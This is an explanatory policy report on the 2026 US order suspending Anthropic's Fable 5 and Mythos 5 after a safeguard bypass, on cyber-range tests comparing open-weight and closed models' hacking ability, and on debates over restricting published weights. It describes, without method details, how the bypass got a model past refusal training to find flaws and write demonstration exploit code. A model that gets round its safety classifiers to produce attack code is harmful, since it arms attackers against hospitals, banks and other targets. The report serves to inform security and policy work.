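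Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, found a way around one of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained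 that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Lutnick could act this quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately impose a licence requirement on a single company without first publishing a draft or asking for comments. BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Lutnick's letter became public when Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

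On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name everyone who would use it.

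The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says is more than 99% effective at blocking the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

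### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under that Act, lets BIS require a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

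A model that is very good at hacking would interest foreign intelligence services, but the order applied equally to a bookkeeper in Canada. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence has a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

A more basic difficulty is that export law applies to exports, and Anthropic had not sent its customers a model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might have been trying to control.

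| What the government might control | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic, for foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Anthropic, for foreigners who might get such answers | The letter named two models, not a kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Anthropic, for every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

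Export law fits model weights best. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so an engineer from India who could copy the weights in San Francisco might need a licence. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's customers, and it could have denied access to some of the engineers who knew how to repair the safeguards.

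A model's answers could also count as technology, because the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the attack tools were on the control list. But the letter listed no such items, and most of Fable 5's answers are unrelated to hacking.

The letter therefore depends mainly on the idea that using a model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the opposite view of ordinary software, concluding that a customer who runs a program on the provider's computers without receiving its source code or technology has not received an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on BIS's website and that companies rely on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 BIS rule under which a deemed export requires the company to reveal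 the technology to a foreigner, not just make access possible. Fable 5 users see the model's answers, but not its weights or source code.

The government's best reply would probably be that a competitor can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its answers, so giving access is close to giving away the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing model answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay describes both kinds of copying as laborious. If Anthropic's reports about its Chinese competitors are right, that understates how practical distillation has become. But the exclusion for object code doesn't depend on how hard the copying is, so the comparison still weakens the government's argument.

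The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, also suggests that BIS lacked this power, since the bill would be unnecessary if BIS could already regulate remote use. This is only moderate evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The administration's November rule on rented chips also suggests that BIS lacked the power, because it controls the shipment of the chips and not their rental.

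Other laws would not have helped much. The Treasury restricts some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, but the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. BIS could have put the models in 0Y521, a temporary category for technologies that are not yet on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests this for the future, since every developer could learn from a published entry which abilities concern the government. A listing would still not settle whether a customer's use of a model counts as an export.

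Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software around Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The company dropped the case after Fable 5 became available again, so the judge never decided whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

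### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic had built Fable 5 on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and trained it to refuse offensive hacking. Officials reasonably feared that anyone who got past that training and the other safeguards might get a hacking tool close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and accused Anthropic of caring more about keeping its product on sale than about safety. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a possible further motive, the concern that a group linked to China might use the bypass.

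Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. With it, Fable 5 found several flaws in software and wrote code to demonstrate one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the bypass only allowed work within the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though it is probably harmless.

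Anthropic was judging its own product, but independent specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised the open letter calling for the ban's removal. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he explains that Mythos 5 could turn flaws into complete attacks that ran by themselves. Fable 5, he says, could not search the whole of Linux, the operating system on most servers, for security flaws, and Amazon had not claimed to have made it do so. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has a professional interest in keeping strong models available. But the bypass matters only to the extent that it added to what attackers could already do, and on the published evidence it added very little.

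The two sides had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass on four questions:

1. How much more can an attacker do with it than with other available tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can other people find or learn the technique?

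Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, since a cheap model could do the same things. A technique that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do would score high on the first two questions and might justify an immediate shutdown.

Stamos made a similar point about the law to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. When the American aviation authority grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule the plane failed to meet and what it must do to fly again, but Anthropic knew neither. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside experts found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic therefore did not object to the power itself, but wanted a law that set out how the government would use it.

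Some people suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models from other companies. Stamos thought either spite or an honest overreaction could explain the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which makes spite less likely to be the whole explanation, although OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic received an order after it.

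### What the order achieved

Anthropic fixed the bypass, and the government gained some influence over future releases. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to help them. It is less clear how much of this was new. Anthropic had been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years, and American and British officials had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Bove concludes that the models returned to roughly their position before the order.

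The order showed most clearly how quickly the government could get a closed model withdrawn. Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user within hours. Nobody could do that with a model whose weights had been published, which is a reason to keep the most dangerous models closed.

Such orders work only on companies that can still withdraw their models, which limits what the orders can do about proliferation. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department could not have stopped the release with a letter, because Z.ai is in China, and once people had the weights there was no service to switch off. An American developer that published its weights would also escape this kind of order, since export rules exempt technology that is already public.

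The order also did not make weights harder to steal. At most it interrupted attempts to distil Fable 5 for 18 days, while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier had predicted that the order wouldn't help. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he argues that other leading companies are at most a few months behind Anthropic and open models less than a year. He also thinks people focus too much on the model, because much of what an AI system can do depends on its scaffold, which he calls a "harness". A company in Prague, he writes, used a much smaller model and a better harness to reproduce the few Anthropic hacking results that outsiders could check. By his account, Fable 5's main contribution was that users no longer needed the expertise to build a harness.

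If Schneier is right, a ban on one model barely delays skilled attackers but may delay unskilled ones for some months. He accepts that a delay could be useful if governments used it to agree on a response, though he doubts they will. His estimate about open models has held up well. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, with its much stronger hacking abilities, about two months after the government lifted the order.

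The order immediately hindered defenders. Hospitals, banks and software companies could not use Fable 5 to look for flaws in their own code, and organisations outside the United States waited longest for Mythos 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* points out that American military bases in Japan depend on Japanese power, water and communications networks, so the United States has its own reasons to want those networks well defended.

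Allied governments took the shutdown as a warning. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had used the "kill switch" Europeans had feared. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands began to describe access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Britain asked for an exemption, reportedly without success (TechRepublic, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* urges Europe to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an earlier order by President Trump.

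Building an alternative will be difficult. Res Publica cites a Stanford University count of 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and only a handful from Europe. A country that wants a capable model Washington can't switch off can download one more cheaply than it can build one. Stamos expects companies to do the same. He cites advice from the security engineer Niels Provos that any business relying on American AI, especially one outside the United States, should now keep an open-weight model as a backup. He also thinks most companies are badly prepared for a sudden change because they have never tested their software with another model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies depended on it. If the government had instead withdrawn Claude Opus 4.8, which businesses already used widely, he thinks computer systems around the world would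 have failed.

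## Kimi K3.1 Pro: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model helps only until people can download one that is just as good. That took about five months for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations on 9 June 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights in November. On 8 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Kimi could attack simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5. No open-weight model had reached that level before, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

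### The December tests

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the institute tested the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for practising attacks. Both models had the same standard hacking tools, no internet connection, and a limit of 200 million tokens per attempt. The testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers.

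The first range, Doing Life, imitates a small company with antivirus software on every machine. The attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the attacker starts outside without a password and can reach only one vulnerable website. Zero Energy is the hardest range, because its builders didn't deliberately add a way in and a security review found no known route.

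| Range | Attempts per model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 10 | 3 complete attacks, step 20 on average | 2 complete attacks, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 10 | 1 complete attack | None, step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | 12 | None | None |

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten pays about $140 for each success.

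Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Kimi succeeded in three of ten, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten, which gives a range of about 3% to 56%. The models could be equally good, or either could be well ahead.

The ranges were also easier than a real target in some ways. Nobody was watching the network, models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and both Doing Life ranges contain a planted route to the end. The institute warns that neither "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". The institute also didn't test how well Kimi writes exploits, the skill that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox.

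Kimi matched the best closed models of June but not those of December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into Zero Energy, and Faisal reports that they succeeded in every run they completed.

When Moonshot announced Kimi, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The British results suggest the reduction was too small to matter much, at least for attacks on networks. The version before the reduction may have been even better at hacking.

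### The tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

AISI had published its first estimate of the gap in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, and the eight hardest would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five tries at every task.

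GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

The open-weight models did worse at long attacks. The institute's older range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

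The published estimate of four to seven months is based on GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

It also compared prices. One full attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help a lot on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, but not much if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

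Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The models had to turn each flaw into an attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average score for the top American models.

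| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws that let the model run any code it liked (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

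The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attack code, so anyone collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of such code. Kimi K3 could have learned to program from Claude without learning to write exploits. This is plausible, but such blocking doesn't seem to hold open-weight models back for long. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, and three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot had a model that could match Mythos 5 on the new ranges.

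### Counting the months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to find an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and count the time between their releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 137 days, or four and a half months, later, on 24 October. That is why the institute says the gap has "broadly held" since July.

But the gap depends on which dates one uses. People could not download K3.1 Pro until November, which adds one to five weeks. Companies also finish training a model well before they release it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Mythos model finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The gap from then to K3.1 Pro's October release is over eight months. Moonshot must also have had some delay between training and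 release, so this figure exaggerates how far its engineers were behind Anthropic's. It is closer to how much warning Anthropic had before K3.1 Pro's release.

Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method to measure the gap in general ability. It combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model scored higher. The gap for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the daily gaps.

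For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. By these scores, K2.6 was level with the closed frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro:

gap on 20 April = 20 April − 18 November = 153 days, or 5 months

If no better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, the gap would have grown to 191 days. The gap grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly.

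Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This lenient rule gives the headline figure, an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. The average would be six months if Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

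All these methods measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open-weight models have today. They don't predict how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. In July AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates measure hacking and others general ability, and the two can differ widely. Barry found a gap of six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index, longer than the four months on its general index. The official testers found Kimi K3 far behind at hacking, but weeks later it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 when Cloutier and colleagues combined four tests of programming, research and office work.

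Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. Training a model for public tests can raise its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, probably because open-weight developers focus more on public scores. It therefore thinks its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

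Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. This test may give a fairer comparison because presumably few developers train for it. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Testers can also underestimate open-weight models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July because it made no special effort to find the instructions and tools that suited them best, an effort that a determined attacker would make.

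The attacker could also let the model work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they take people. Since 2024, the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

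But when the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is worth

log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress

If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to pay for five times as many could more than make up the gap. Users of closed models can spend more too, but a comparison made with a small budget is a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do with an open-weight model.

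Unreleased models make the true gap larger than any of these estimates, because outsiders can usually compare only what companies have released. AISI points out that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

The most recent estimate of the general gap comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. On 3 December, his *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind.

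| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
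| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4½ months |

Four to seven months seems a reasonable summary of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking in 2026. The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI's figures fell after 2025, but Epoch's general gap rose slightly over roughly the same period. The differences are also small compared with the effect of choosing another test or another rule for ties.

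### What a few months are worth

One view of these numbers is that withholding a dangerous model achieves very little. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because it was so good at hacking. Within a month, OpenAI had a model nearly as good. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still ban people who misused it. By late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had written that comparable models "have now arrived" in the form of GLM-5.3, which anyone could download.

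The delay also helps only those who can use the better model in the meantime. A hospital that was not on Anthropic's list could not get Mythos 5, and Fable 5 blocked much of the work a security team would want to do. K3.1 Pro may be the first model this strong that such a hospital can use freely, but it became available to criminals on the same day.

The other view is that closed models keep improving too. By the time K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI's newest models could break into a network that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. If the gap persists, the models with the most dangerous abilities at any given time will be closed ones, whose developers can watch for misuse and cut off users' access.

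The gap between open-weight and closed models can grow in ability while staying constant in months. The best score on Epoch's general index rose by about 6 points in the five months from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In the next seven months it rose by about 15, to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the scores are comparable, an open-weight model five months behind in November was further behind in ability than one five months behind in April.

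Both views are right about the facts, and which matters more depends on the danger. A steady lead keeps helping against hacking, because defenders can continue to fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. It helps less against a biological weapon, which may have no quick defence.

Even for hacking, it is unclear whether defenders can keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that the risks of AI hacking began to materialise in October 2026, when researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. He notes reports that emergency response teams were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working.

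Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap gives a similar date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap holds, open-weight models would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Anyone may then be able to download a model that can break into a simulated network with no known weaknesses.

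### What could widen or close the gap

Most developers of leading open-weight models have much less computing power than the big American companies, but so far this has delayed them less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier and trained with about 86 times as much computation (a speculative 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). Better methods and perhaps distillation made up for the difference in computing power.

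This may not continue. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, and most of it ends up in the United States. If the next big improvement comes from something only very large clusters can do, such as far more training by trial and error, open-weight developers could fall further behind.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did. They measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each cycle. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They say the time has halved with each cycle since the one that began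 with GPT-3.5.

Three cycles are not much evidence, and the choice of starting model for each cycle affects the result. Matching the first model of a cycle is also easier than matching the frontier, which has advanced by then. During the latest cycle, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average. But if the pattern is real, the gap should widen suddenly after the next discovery and then close faster than in earlier cycles.

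The cost of running published models could slow their spread. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each, so just holding the model in memory requires 19 H100 chips. Most people will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could in principle refuse suspicious customers. This obstacle is temporary too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of at most a year earlier.

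Paying for training is a harder problem for the developers. Anyone may host a published model, so a company that spent nothing on training it can compete with its developer. The hosting company Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. As training runs get more expensive, fewer companies may be willing to give their models away.

Government reviews could also shrink the gap between release dates by delaying closed models, even if open-weight developers work no faster. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models for hacking risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open-weight ones.

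Developers' decisions about whether to publish their models' weights probably affect the gap most quickly. Meta used to publish its best models, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark, released in April 2026, private. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that closed models first passed on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights, the gap on 20 April would have been about two and a half months instead of five. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed while publishing others.

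The gap could also widen suddenly, because a few Chinese companies, mainly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, have produced most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. If they all stopped publishing and Amazon's Ergo were the best open-weight model left, the gap on Raschka's measure would nearly double, to about six months. It would then keep growing until somebody published a better model, though everyone who had already downloaded K3.1 Pro would still have it.

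## Proposals to restrict the publication of model weights

The gap between open-weight and closed models would widen fastest if developers stopped publishing weights, or if a government made them stop. American and Chinese officials considered restrictions in 2026, but neither government had banned publication by early December. The United States had barred one Chinese company's technology from federal computers, and China had drafted export controls that leave open releases largely unaffected.

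### The 2024 decision to wait

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. NTIA found the evidence on marginal risk (the danger a published model adds to what people can already do without it) too limited to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It also feared that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence.

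NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence on each kind of risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. Officials would watch closed models for early warning of new abilities. The time before an open-weight model matched those abilities would be their "policymaking runway". NTIA warned that restrictions work best before an open-weight model has an ability, because the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

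That plan was sensible in 2024, but it depended on officials acting before open models caught up with closed ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had comparable hacking capabilities, less than five months later. In between, the government briefly restricted two closed models and no open ones. NTIA had admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and it had not settled which law would allow a restriction.

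### What Washington debated in 2026

The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 renewed the debate over restricting open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Others were more supportive of openness, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that David Sacks had publicly championed open weights.

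Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Willison (2026) counted 235 companies by early August. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of them also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

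Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company statement on 27 July, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, because in biology a model might quickly help someone make a virus, while vaccines and other defences could take years.

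Mandatory testing could still amount to a ban on the most dangerous open-weight models. A closed model with dangerous abilities might pass because its safeguards work, but a published model can't count on safeguards, so it would probably have to lack those abilities. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good, and points out that the company has never released one. His accusation goes too far, since the testing proposals that Amodei praises would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but developers of the strongest open-weight models would have reason to worry.

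Sanctions would target the companies instead of their models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Z.ai's case suggests the effect would be weaker, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Z.ai has been listed since January 2025, but Hugging Face, a New York-based company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself in 2026. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all, but the main statute behind them exempts informational materials, which might include published weights.

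The government has more freedom to restrict its own use of AI models. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order protects federal data, but private companies can still use DeepSeek's models.

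The least coercive option is to develop better American open-weight models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls for the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal shield, or safe harbour, for American developers who publish weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

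| Option | Main supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban American companies from using Chinese models | Some administration officials | Not adopted |
| Require tests before publishing capable models | Anthropic, for open and closed models alike | No federal requirement |
| Keep Chinese models out of government | Department of Homeland Security | DeepSeek banned from federal civilian systems |
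| Sanction or blacklist developers | Some administration officials | Z.ai on the Entity List since January 2025, wider sanctions threatened |
| Support American open-weight models | House committees, technology companies, some think tanks | Bill advancing in Congress in September |

An American alternative could win over businesses that choose Chinese models for their price, but it would do little about criminals, who can pick whichever model is best at hacking.

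### What the House committees found

The joint House report of 20 November gives the fullest official account of why Americans use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the committees also examined American policy and concluded that it left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance.

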